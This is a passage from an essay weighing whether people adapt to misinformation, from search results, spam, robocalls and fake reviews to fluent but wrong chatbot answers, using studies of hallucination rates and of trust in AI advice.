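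People are often told to "look it up", which is simpler than lateral reading but can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without searching online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

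In the second, 1,010 people rated a false article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false. Waiting three months or more, so that corrections had time to appear, made little difference, and false stories about COVID-19 produced a similar effect.

The fifth experiment recorded people's Google results, which suggest an explanation. Some searches lead to a data void, a topic or phrase for which the search engine has few good pages. For example, one false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase reliable outlets had no reason to use. Among searches that mentioned famine, 63% of those that included "engineered" returned at least one unreliable site, and none of the others did. Several such pages looked like independent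 confirmation to the searcher, although unreliable sites often copy each other's stories.

About 9% of searches consisted of the false article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. The researchers did not assign search results at random, so they can't be sure that bad results caused the false beliefs. But people who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false story than people who had not searched.

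Searching also increased belief in true stories, by 15 points in the fifth experiment compared with 10.7 for false ones. So it mostly made people more willing to believe whatever they were checking. At those rates, someone who checked ten stories, nine of them true, would gain about 1.35 true beliefs and 0.11 false ones, which is a net benefit. But people usually check stories they doubt, so the real share of false stories is probably higher.

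The result is also somewhat fragile. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and when the researchers kept only the articles with a clear verdict, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies. Searching seemed to help in another experiment, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, these viewers had doubted the videos from the start, and sites that debunk well-known COVID-19 myths are easy to find. Searching probably helps when good sources have already covered the claim in the words people search for.

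Aslett and colleagues tested the simple advice to search online, which is much easier to spread than six lessons in lateral reading. Lateral readers usually search for the name of the source instead of the headline, so they avoid the wording that leads to unreliable results. Aslett and colleagues considered teaching lateral reading promising but in need of more testing.

### Using rankings to change opinions

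Someone who controls the order of search results may be able to influence opinions without publishing anything false. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine whose results favoured one candidate. The researchers concluded that such rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Many participants did not notice the bias.

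Later studies by Epstein's group found similar effects. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested the method on 1,137 Americans without strong views on subjects such as fracking, and it also shifted their opinions. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, repeated exposure made the effect larger. The number of people who intended to vote for the favoured candidate was 14.3% above its starting level after one biased search and 22.6% above it after three.

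These percentages are relative to a candidate's initial number of supporters. If 100 of 200 people support a candidate, a rise of 14.3% brings the total to about 114, so the candidate's share goes from 50% to 57%. A shift that large among all voters would decide most close elections, but the experiments recruited people who were easy to persuade. Several asked Americans about an Australian election they knew little about. Participants had one source of information, read it for up to 15 minutes, and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Real voters also hear from friends, news programmes and the other side's campaign, and have weeks to forget what they read. The Indian experiment took place during a real election, but it too used the mock search engine.

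The experiments show that people who have little other information will follow a biased ranking, and that many won't notice the bias. They don't establish that any search company has changed an election, or how large the effect would be if one tried. They are stronger evidence against the claim that users learned to check rankings, because the participants had years of experience with search engines and it gave them little protection.

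Outsiders can send people to a data void without changing Google's rankings. Someone making a video might tell viewers to "do the research" and suggest a search phrase that appears only on sites that share the video maker's views. The viewers then think they have found the evidence for themselves. Google used to show a banner on some of these searches, warning that the results might not be reliable. Robertson and colleagues found the warning on only 301 of their 1.4 million searches in October 2023. Using their own software, they classified Google's results as deserving the warning 29 to 58 times as often. People could also avoid the warning by limiting a search to a single website, even a low-quality one.

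The banner did not appear in any of the searches from September 2024. Many of the searches that had once triggered it, including one about "vril lizards" (mythical parasites from a conspiracy theory), still returned poor sites. Google had apparently dropped the warning without improving the results much. Users who relied on it could not have known that its absence was no longer a sign of better results.

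### How users trained the engines

Users did help search engines to adapt, mostly without knowing it. Joachims and colleagues had tracked users' eyes to find out whether an engine could learn from clicks. Click counts alone would be misleading, because the top result gets many clicks just for being on top. They suggested using clicks to compare results instead. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, the third probably looked better than the other two. These comparisons agreed with human judges about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5%.

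Search engines now use clicks to adjust their rankings, so each search can slightly improve the next person's results. But clicks only show which pages look useful, and a convincing false page can look very useful. This may help explain why engines became much better at finding relevant pages while spammers and data voids remained a problem.

Most of the adaptation to bad search results came from changes to the search engines. There is little evidence that ordinary users became more wary of trusting results because they ranked highly, and the clearest improvements in their judgement came from lessons or professional training. Bevendorff and colleagues cite research in which ordinary German users knew little about search optimisation, and those who knew least tended to trust Google most. Search is therefore a poor precedent for expecting people to learn to spot chatbot errors through use alone,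 though it gives more reason to expect AI companies to reduce manipulation, as long as they keep paying for the work.

Chatbots also provide less of the feedback that helped improve search engines. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so users can't choose a better result, and they behave the same way whether the answer they accept is true or false. Links to sources allow lateral reading, but only for people who open them or search elsewhere.

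## Cases of poor adaptation that the argument leaves out

People who say "we coped before" think of email, Wikipedia and web search partly because nearly everyone still uses them, despite abuse by spammers and vandals. Tools that people gave up come to mind less often. Judging only by the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias. For example, a list of investment funds with ten-year records makes investing look safer than it was because it omits the funds that closed in the meantime, often after poor results.

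If the reference class (the set of past cases behind a prediction) is "information tools that people abused", it should include tools that became useless or that people stopped trusting. Four candidates are Usenet, the telephone, the comment sections of news sites, and online product reviews. These four are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having gone badly, but they help to show what the three famous successes had that other tools lacked.

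### Usenet

Graduate students at Duke University created Usenet, a system of discussion groups called newsgroups that no single organisation owned, in 1979. Each server passed copies of new messages to neighbouring servers until every server had them. In early 1994, as Techdirt recounts, the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel decided to advertise their immigration services there. According to Living Internet's *Usenet Commercialism History*, their advertisement for a $99 service went to more than 6,000 newsgroups at once, and the commercial messages that followed made some newsgroups almost unusable.

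Usenet's users did try to filter spam. The system allowed a "cancel" message, which instructed servers to delete an earlier post, and volunteers wrote programs that cancelled spam. They agreed to count a message as spam if it scored 20 or more within 45 days. The score was calculated by taking the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy went to, then adding up the results for all copies. One copy sent to 100 groups scored 10, while 100 separate copies sent to one group each scored 100. The formula ignored the message's content, which spared the volunteers some arguments about censorship. But servers could not reliably verify who had sent a cancel. People forged cancels to delete messages they disliked, and many server operators stopped accepting them.

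Web forums, and later social media, took over most of Usenet's discussion, and their owners could ban spammers. Google ended access to newsgroups through its website in February 2024, explaining that legitimate activity had declined because users had moved to newer formats, and that much of what remained was file sharing and spam. Spam was only one cause of the decline. The newer sites were easier to use, and many servers could no longer handle the traffic, so Usenet might have shrunk even without Canter and Siegel.

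The volunteers and server operators bore the burden of the clean-up, and regular participants lost communities that did not always re-form elsewhere. Usenet became pleasant again once it had too few readers to be worth spamming. In *google groups going away feb 22*, John (2024), a server operator, wrote that Google's service had sent so much spam that many servers already dropped all its messages. He added that most other spammers had also left now that people considered Usenet dead, and that the remaining newsgroups were "quite active and useful".

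### Phones that people stopped answering

Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Some are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but many are frauds. The United States has tried harder to stop robocalls than it tried to save Usenet. Congress passed a law against them in 2019, and from 2021 phone companies had to start authenticating calls.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal from the federal telephone regulator, explains how call authentication works. The phone company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature and a rating. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number displayed. B and C mean it knows less. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating to decide whether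 to block the call or label it as spam.

The system works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found signatures on 54.8% of the calls its customers received (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TNS, another vendor, put the share at 85% for calls between the largest carriers in 2025. Even when a signature is valid, people often can't tell who is calling, as the FCC admitted in October 2025.

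The ratings also depend on companies that may profit from carrying robocalls, and the FCC believes that the wish for revenue deters some companies from checking whom they do business with. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of those calls in August 2026. The ratings are somewhat informative, since TransNexus identified 7.8% of all C-rated calls as robocalls, compared with 1.6% of A-rated ones. But they aren't accurate enough to block calls on the rating alone. At those rates, about 80 of every 1,000 incoming calls would have a C, and blocking them all would stop six robocalls and about 74 other calls.

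Punishment of illegal callers has been weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that they rarely pay their fines. The FCC must pass unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023. Many fraudulent calls also start abroad. Cutting off phone companies that carry the calls looks more promising because there are few main offenders. One firm told the FCC that 25 carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed.

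The results so far are poor. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found that scam and telemarketing calls averaged 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 and slightly above the average for 2019, before the law. Only 44% of phone companies said they had fully installed authentication, down from 47% a year earlier. This last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts all companies equally regardless of size, and the fall may partly reflect more honest filings after the FCC introduced a $10,000 penalty for false ones.

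Unwanted calls declined in 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), but the average victim of a scam call lost $3,973 in the first half of the year, up from $3,690 a year before. The count in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) includes legal calls. The FCC is still adding defences. In September it proposed a scorecard for phone companies (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*), and in November it voted to bar several Chinese firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The Congressional Research Service warns that call numbers often rebound after a new countermeasure, so one better year is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

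Meanwhile, most Americans don't answer calls from unknown numbers, which may be how they protect themselves from robocalls. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020), only 19% of the 10,211 adults surveyed said they generally picked up. Another 67% let the phone ring but checked for a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. The survey did not establish why, and some people may just have been busy. Americans seem unusually wary. YouGov found that 13% of them often answered unknown numbers, compared with 32% of people in India.

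Much of the harm from screening out spam calls falls on honest callers. Gallup's *Spam and Call-Blocking Apps Challenge Survey Researchers* describes blocking apps as another obstacle for pollsters, whose response rates had been falling for decades. A survey for the privacy company Cloaked, reported by ConsumerAffairs, found that 66% of Americans had missed an important call while screening for spam. Health care providers and employers were among the most common callers. Cloaked profits from worry about spam, so the figure may be an overestimate.

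The damage is also easy to exaggerate. Many people feared that unanswered phones would defeat COVID-19 contact tracing, in which health workers call people who may have been exposed. *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* reports that in New Haven, Connecticut, 17% of the 1,160 infected people whom tracers phoned neither answered nor called back. But the tracers had no correct number for 31% of all reported cases, a bigger problem that robocalls did not cause.

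### Comment sections and product reviews

In the 2000s most news sites let readers comment under articles. Many comments were abusive or off topic, and some were advertisements. Popular Science closed its comments in 2013, citing an experiment in which rude comments under a neutral article about nanotechnology polarised readers' views of the risks. Reuters closed comments on its news stories in 2014, and NPR, the American public radio network, did so in 2016.

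NPR's figures help explain the decision. Its site had nearly 33 million users in July 2016, of whom about 19,400 commented, or roughly one in 1,700. A publisher who paid moderators was spending money on a very small share of the audience. The New York Times kept its comments, but in 2017 its 14 moderators were reading about 11,000 a day, nearly 800 each, and could open only about a tenth of articles for discussion. It then adopted software that helped moderators sort comments, which allowed it to open more articles.

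Publishers who closed their comments usually told readers to use social media instead. That saved the publishers money and left moderation to companies such as Facebook and Twitter. Most readers probably noticed no difference, but those who had written useful comments lost a place where the journalist and other readers of the same article would see them.

Fake product reviews are harder to deal with because a good fake looks like an honest review. Sellers recruit people through social media to buy a product, give it five stars and get their money back. Because these reviewers did buy the product, a "verified purchase" label gives no protection. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited such reviewers on Facebook. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average it took more than 100 days, and by then the sellers had profited from them. After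 the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many buyers felt cheated.

Estimates of how common fake reviews are vary with the site and the method. Research for the British government in 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on shopping sites were fake. Luca and Zervas (2016) found that Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of reviews of Boston restaurants as suspicious. Neither figure is a direct count of fake reviews, and Yelp's software must have filtered out an unknown number of honest reviews and missed an unknown number of convincing fakes.

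A US Federal Trade Commission rule, issued in August 2024 and in force since that October, bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and allows fines for each violation. It does not generally make shopping sites liable for fake reviews that others post, although the sites are best placed to find them. Sellers abroad may also be as hard to fine as robocallers. Buyers and honest sellers have borne most of the harm. Some buyers turn to professional testers instead, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that search results for product reviews also have a spam problem.

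Reviews are the least clear failure of the four. People still use them, and a product with thousands of good reviews is probably better than one with thousands of bad ones. But after more than twenty years, shoppers have no dependable way to tell a paid review from a real one.

### How much the choice of cases matters

A simple formula shows how much the argument depends on which cases it includes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule of succession for estimating the chance that the next case will be a success:

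(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule starts by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which stops a short run of successes from producing a forecast of 100%.

Email, Wikipedia and search are three successes in three cases, which gives an estimate of 4/5, or 80%. Adding the four poor outcomes makes it three successes in seven cases and lowers the estimate to 4/9, or about 44%, even though nothing about LLMs has changed.

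Neither figure is a real forecast, because the rule treats every case as equally relevant and counts each one as separate evidence, although some of the same criminals move between email, phone calls and texts. Someone could also raise the estimate by adding successes, such as the blocking of pop-up advertisements by web browsers.

The estimate also depends on what counts as success, which is just as open to dispute. If email counts as a failure because reported losses to online fraud keep rising, two of the seven cases are successes and the estimate is 33%. If Usenet and comment sections count as successes because their users moved elsewhere, five of the seven are successes and the estimate is 67%.

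### When leaving counts as coping

Optimists can reasonably reply that people who leave a bad tool for a better one have adapted. If adaptation means a lasting fall in harm, it should not matter whether people still use the old tool.

This reply works if the substitute does the same job and the harm doesn't follow people to it. It nearly works for Usenet. Forums and social media gave most people a place to talk, and their owners could remove spam. But users lost a public discussion system that no company controlled, which mattered a great deal to some of them and not at all to most. In the case of comment sections, the reply works for the publishers, but much of the abuse moved to social media.

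People have adapted poorly to robocalls. Many robocallers switched to text messages after the 2021 crackdown. Americans received about 7 billion automated texts that year and about 19 billion in 2024, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month*. The FCC has declined to require authentication for texts, saying the technology needs more study. The Congressional Research Service reports that losses to impostor scams passed $3.5 billion in reported cases in 2025, and that automated texts were the most common way for these scams to reach people. Letting calls go to voicemail works fairly well when a friend is calling, but poorly when a hospital needs an answer within minutes.

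Withdrawal also makes it harder for strangers to reach each other. In *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email?*, the email expert Levine (2024) considered accepting mail only from people one already knows. That would replace the spam problem with an "introduction problem", which Levine thought was, if anything, harder. New businesses and job applicants have to contact people who have never heard of them. The people who withdraw feel safer, but counts of fraud losses leave out the harm to those who cannot reach them.

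Avoiding LLMs may be harder than leaving Usenet was. A person can stop using chatbots, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and doctors, lawyers and employers may use an LLM without telling the people they deal with.

### What the better outcomes had in common

Four features seem to have favoured adaptation:

- **A capable and willing filterer.** Some company or group could remove errors and had a good reason to do it.
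- **Visible errors.** Users or volunteers could recognise a bad item quickly.
- **Cheap reversal.** Someone could undo the damage at little cost.
- **Identifiable senders.** Whoever did the filtering could link an item to a source with a record.

| | Capable and willing filterer | Visible errors | Cheap reversal | Identifiable senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Yes | Mostly | Yes, before anyone pays | Partly |
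| Wikipedia vandalism | Yes | Crude vandalism only | Yes | Partly |
| Search spam | Yes | Often not | Yes | Partly |
| Usenet spam | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Robocalls | Able, often unwilling | Usually, after answering | No, once money is gone | Rarely |
| News comments | Able, often unwilling | Mostly | Yes | Rarely |
| Fake reviews | Able, partly willing | No | Partly | Rarely |

The entries are rough judgements. With seven cases and four features, it would be easy to find another list of features that fits as well, especially for someone who already knows how each case turned out. Still, errors that were easy to see were clearly not enough for good adaptation. Anyone could see that the green card advertisement was spam, while much search spam fooled readers, yet search did better. Errors that were easy to undo were not enough either, since a news site could delete a comment with a click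 but first had to pay someone to read the comments.

The clearest difference between the three good outcomes and the four poor ones is whether someone was able and willing to do the filtering. The other features probably help mainly by making filtering easier, as blocklists did for email and page histories did for Wikipedia.

A company's willingness to filter depends largely on whom it serves. An email provider that delivers too much spam loses users, so it has a strong reason to block it. A phone company that originates robocalls earns money from the callers, while the people who are harmed are often another company's customers. A shopping site has mixed incentives, because it wants buyers to trust its reviews over the long term but also earns money on each sale that a fake review produces.

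LLMs look more like email than the telephone on this point, because a hallucination misleads the provider's own customers. But as with careless speech, customers put little pressure on the provider to fix errors they don't notice.

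## Whether users learn to spot errors in fluent AI answers

Years of using search engines did little to stop people from trusting a page just because it ranked high, which is a discouraging precedent for learning to notice LLM errors. Chatbots could turn out differently, because people can question them and many users have had several years to find out what chatbots get wrong.

### How often current models are wrong

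The number of errors a user encounters depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 to test factual knowledge in fields such as business, health and law. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

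Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model can therefore give more right answers than other models and also more wrong ones. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right but had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. On the same 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones.

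The questions are difficult, and models must answer them from memory, so people who ask ordinary questions of a chatbot that searches the web should see fewer errors. Hallucination rates have also fallen quickly in some models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 11% for a later generation of Google's models. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain the fall.

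Error rates also depend on the task. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study in which journalists from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one serious fault in 45% of the answers, though in some the only serious fault was a missing or misleading source. About 20% had major accuracy problems. The data site Voronoi slightly overstates the result when it says chatbots misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. The study is now more than a year old, and the models have changed since.

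Differences between AI models make it harder to learn from experience. Most spam looked similar on every email service, so a person who learned to recognise it could use the skill anywhere. Someone who has learned how far to trust Gemini 4 Carbon will trust Claude Fable 5.1 too much if they apply the same habits, and may have to relearn how far to trust either model after an update.

### Five rounds of advice

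The best evidence on whether people learn which models to trust comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which guards against picking out the most striking results afterwards.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, in text chats averaging just over a minute. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, it built a record of being always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often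 people switched to the assistant's answer in that last round.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each chat, but the 128 in the second didn't. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and made the last round harder for the assistant, which had to argue against the correct answer the student had been most sure of.

| Share who took the assistant's advice in the last round | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
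|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, student unsure (experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback, student unsure (experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Feedback, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | 67% | – | 21% |
| No feedback, student sure and correct (experiment 3) | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, the students became much less willing to follow an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right. In the third experiment they followed the wrong one more, 48% to 38%, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

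The assistant's advice in that round was always false, and 67% of the students who had come to trust it after it proved reliable gave up a correct answer to follow it. This was bad luck more than bad judgement. By the rule of succession, an adviser that has been right four times out of four has about an 83% chance of being right the next time, so people who rely on a good tool will sometimes be misled. The participants' own confidence was a much worse guide. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

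People could spot some false claims. In the third experiment's early chats without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with a student, the student adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But students whose assistant had been wrong did not conclude that it was unreliable, and in the last round they were no warier of it than students whose assistant had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to blame the assistant without someone confirming that it was wrong.

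Knowing that a tool was unreliable did not always stop people from following its advice either. In the first experiment, students whose assistant had been wrong every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the last question. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, and would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. People who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting false advice about it, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better.

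The fourth experiment compared LLM and human advisers and gave feedback to all 263 decision-makers, who were American adults with an average age of about 37. Over all five rounds, people ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an LLM and 65% when it was a human. In the first round, before the advisers had any track record, people who initially disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time for LLMs and 50% for humans. People trusted the LLMs from the start and withdrew that trust only after seeing errors, whereas Mercier's theory of vigilance would suggest that people start out wary of an unfamiliar adviser and come to trust it as it proves reliable.

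These percentages may not hold in everyday use. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. The researchers chose hard questions, on which the students scored 49%, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. Nobody earned money for correct answers. The assistant also argued for false answers on purpose, and an LLM that makes an unintentional mistake may defend it less well or admit it when challenged.

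The researchers also told participants not to look anything up, and excluded those who admitted doing so. The experiments therefore measure whether people can recognise a false answer from the conversation alone, and provide little evidence of how often people check other websites outside the laboratory. But the comparison between people with and without feedback doesn't depend on these details, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third experiment. Most chatbot users are closer to the group without feedback. Someone who asks about a diet or a career may wait years for the outcome, and then be unable to tell how much the advice affected it.

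### What changes over months of use

Five short chats in one sitting are not much like a year of using a chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a longer period, using records from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They chose people who had not used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new to it, and compared each person's early conversations with their later ones.

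Individual users' habits barely changed. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of conversations that completed the user's task rose by 2% at most. The differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes in any one person's behaviour. Frequent users wrote more complex requests and completed more tasks from the start.

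Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, because the people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. A change in a survey average can therefore look like learning when only the mix of users has changed. Suppose 100 people each check 10% of a chatbot's answers, and then another 100 people start using it who each check 30%. The average rises from 10% to 20%, although nobody has learned anything. Newcomers may also explain the fall in clicks on spam links in the Pew surveys.

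The study measured habits, such as how long people's messages were and what subjects they asked about, not whether people noticed errors. Someone could learn to check every date without changing either habit. The measure of completed tasks was also weak, because an LLM did the labelling, and two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed with each other on only 62% of it.

Over time, users narrowed the range of things they used Copilot for by roughly 10% to 30%, which could be a sign of learning. They may have dropped the tasks it did badly, or they may just have settled into a routine. We can't tell which from the records, but some people in other studies did abandon certain uses after bad experiences.

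### People who cut back

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university in 2025, 35 of whom used LLMs. Thirty-one of the 36 said they checked answers against other sources, and 22 had stopped using LLMs for particular tasks after failures. One no longer asked LLMs for research papers, because weeding out the invented ones took as long as finding real ones.

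Another student had used ChatGPT for about two years to write code for statistics. One day a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in. The program included a function that made up the results the student had hoped to see. The student went back to manuals and search engines, and now uses the LLM only when those fail.

These students adapted mostly by restricting what they used LLMs for. All but one of the 36 had set limits, such as not using LLMs for important writing. Like the rule against citing Wikipedia, such limits work even for people who can't recognise a false statement. Setting them takes less effort than becoming good at spotting errors, and is probably more reliable.

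Graduate students also get better feedback than most people. Their code fails, their supervisors ask questions, and nonexistent references are easy to expose. Interviews rely on self-reports, too, and a researcher may not want to admit to trusting a chatbot blindly.

Students in a Canadian university course on research methods could use LLMs for weekly assignments but got another kind of feedback from three exams, in which they had to do the same kinds of task unaided. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) reports that 23 of the 68 students used LLMs at least once. In the first exam, those who had used them averaged 71%, compared with 80% for the rest. By the third exam, the averages were 80% and 82%.

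Sixteen of the 23 students were light users, and they cut back further. About three of them used an LLM for each assignment before the first exam, but only about one did after the second. The other seven used LLMs for at least half of their submitted work, and two of them increased their use partway through. These seven scored seven or eight points lower than the light users on every exam. After the first exam, one of them began relying on LLM summaries of the assigned papers, and that student's marks fell from 65% to 48% to 38%.

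Park and colleagues see encouraging signs that many students can work out for themselves how to use LLMs without harming their learning. That is plausible, but the groups were tiny, and students chose whether to use LLMs, so weaker students may have used them more. The gap also narrowed partly because the other students' marks fell in the second exam. And the LLM users found out when using an LLM was lowering their marks, not which of its statements were false.

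In less selective surveys, responses to bad experiences are more mixed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two thirds of those who used LLMs said they had come across a hallucination. 49% said hallucinations had not affected their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the last group seem to have lost their trust when they read the survey's example of a hallucination, and may have used LLMs for months before that without noticing one.

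Some people had been sceptical from the beginning, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a failure to learn. Only six expressed unrestricted trust, and about one in ten said they trusted an LLM less when more was at stake, which is reasonable. But larger surveys that Ryser and colleagues cite suggest that people often don't act on this caution. A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and in a survey by the accounting firm EY, fewer than one in three users checked regularly.

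### Why good writing hides mistakes

Bad spelling used to help people recognize spam. Suppose 40% of scam emails contain a glaring mistake, compared with 4% of genuine ones. A mistake then multiplies the odds that an email is a scam by ten. If scammers use an LLM to correct their English, and only 4% of their emails still contain mistakes, a mistake no longer changes those odds, even though the emails are just as dishonest.

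Scammers may also have benefited from crude emails. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd story saves the scammer time, because sceptical people delete it at once and nearly everyone who replies is worth a long correspondence. If Herley was right, the public's apparent success in learning to spot scams was partly due to scammers choosing not to fool people who were likely to back out later.

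Fluency is a reasonable sign of accuracy when a person does the writing, because someone who can explain a tax rule clearly has usually studied it. An LLM can write equally well about rules it has right and rules it has wrong, so its fluency doesn't indicate accuracy, but readers still rely on it. Among the people in Ryser and colleagues' survey who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they had recognized them by their poor quality. Readers who depend on this clue will catch only the clumsy errors. They will notice fewer errors as models become more polished, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* pointed out in May 2026.

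In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students had no conversation with the LLM and just saw a message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer. Only 17% of them switched in the last round, compared with 42% of those who chatted with it. Both groups knew or could guess that the advice came from a machine, so most of the effect came from the explanations and not from a belief that computers are always right. Even an honest model can mislead people this way, because it also explains its wrong answers.

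In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read an LLM's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

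References can have a similar effect. In experiments reviewed by Ryser and colleagues, people trusted answers with references more, even if the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust usually fell once they looked the references up, so the presence of references misleads mainly people who don't check them.

### Warnings and links

An AI tool could show users which answers are doubtful when they can't tell for themselves. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, so that explanations of doubtful answers expressed uncertainty. Without any training, people then estimated the model's accuracy more accurately and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

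Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested similar warnings with 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

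A warning helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. If a model attaches one to everything, people will presumably learn to skip it. Providers may also hesitate to use warnings because, in the same experiment, warnings lowered people's confidence in the system. A company whose chatbot often expresses doubt could lose customers to one whose chatbot always sounds sure, unless customers can find out which is more accurate. Public tests such as AA-Omniscience provide some of that information, but most chatbot users have probably never heard of them.

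Links to sources are the other common aid, but few people use them. Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in about 1% of cases. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of cases, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

At a click rate of 1%, people will catch very few errors by opening the sources. Most people also never find out whether the linked page supports the summary, so they miss the feedback that could teach them how far to trust it. The low click rate doesn't prove that people were misled, however. Someone who wants to know when a film came out doesn't need to open the source, and searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. People may also be more likely to follow links on medical or financial questions.

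### When errors become rare

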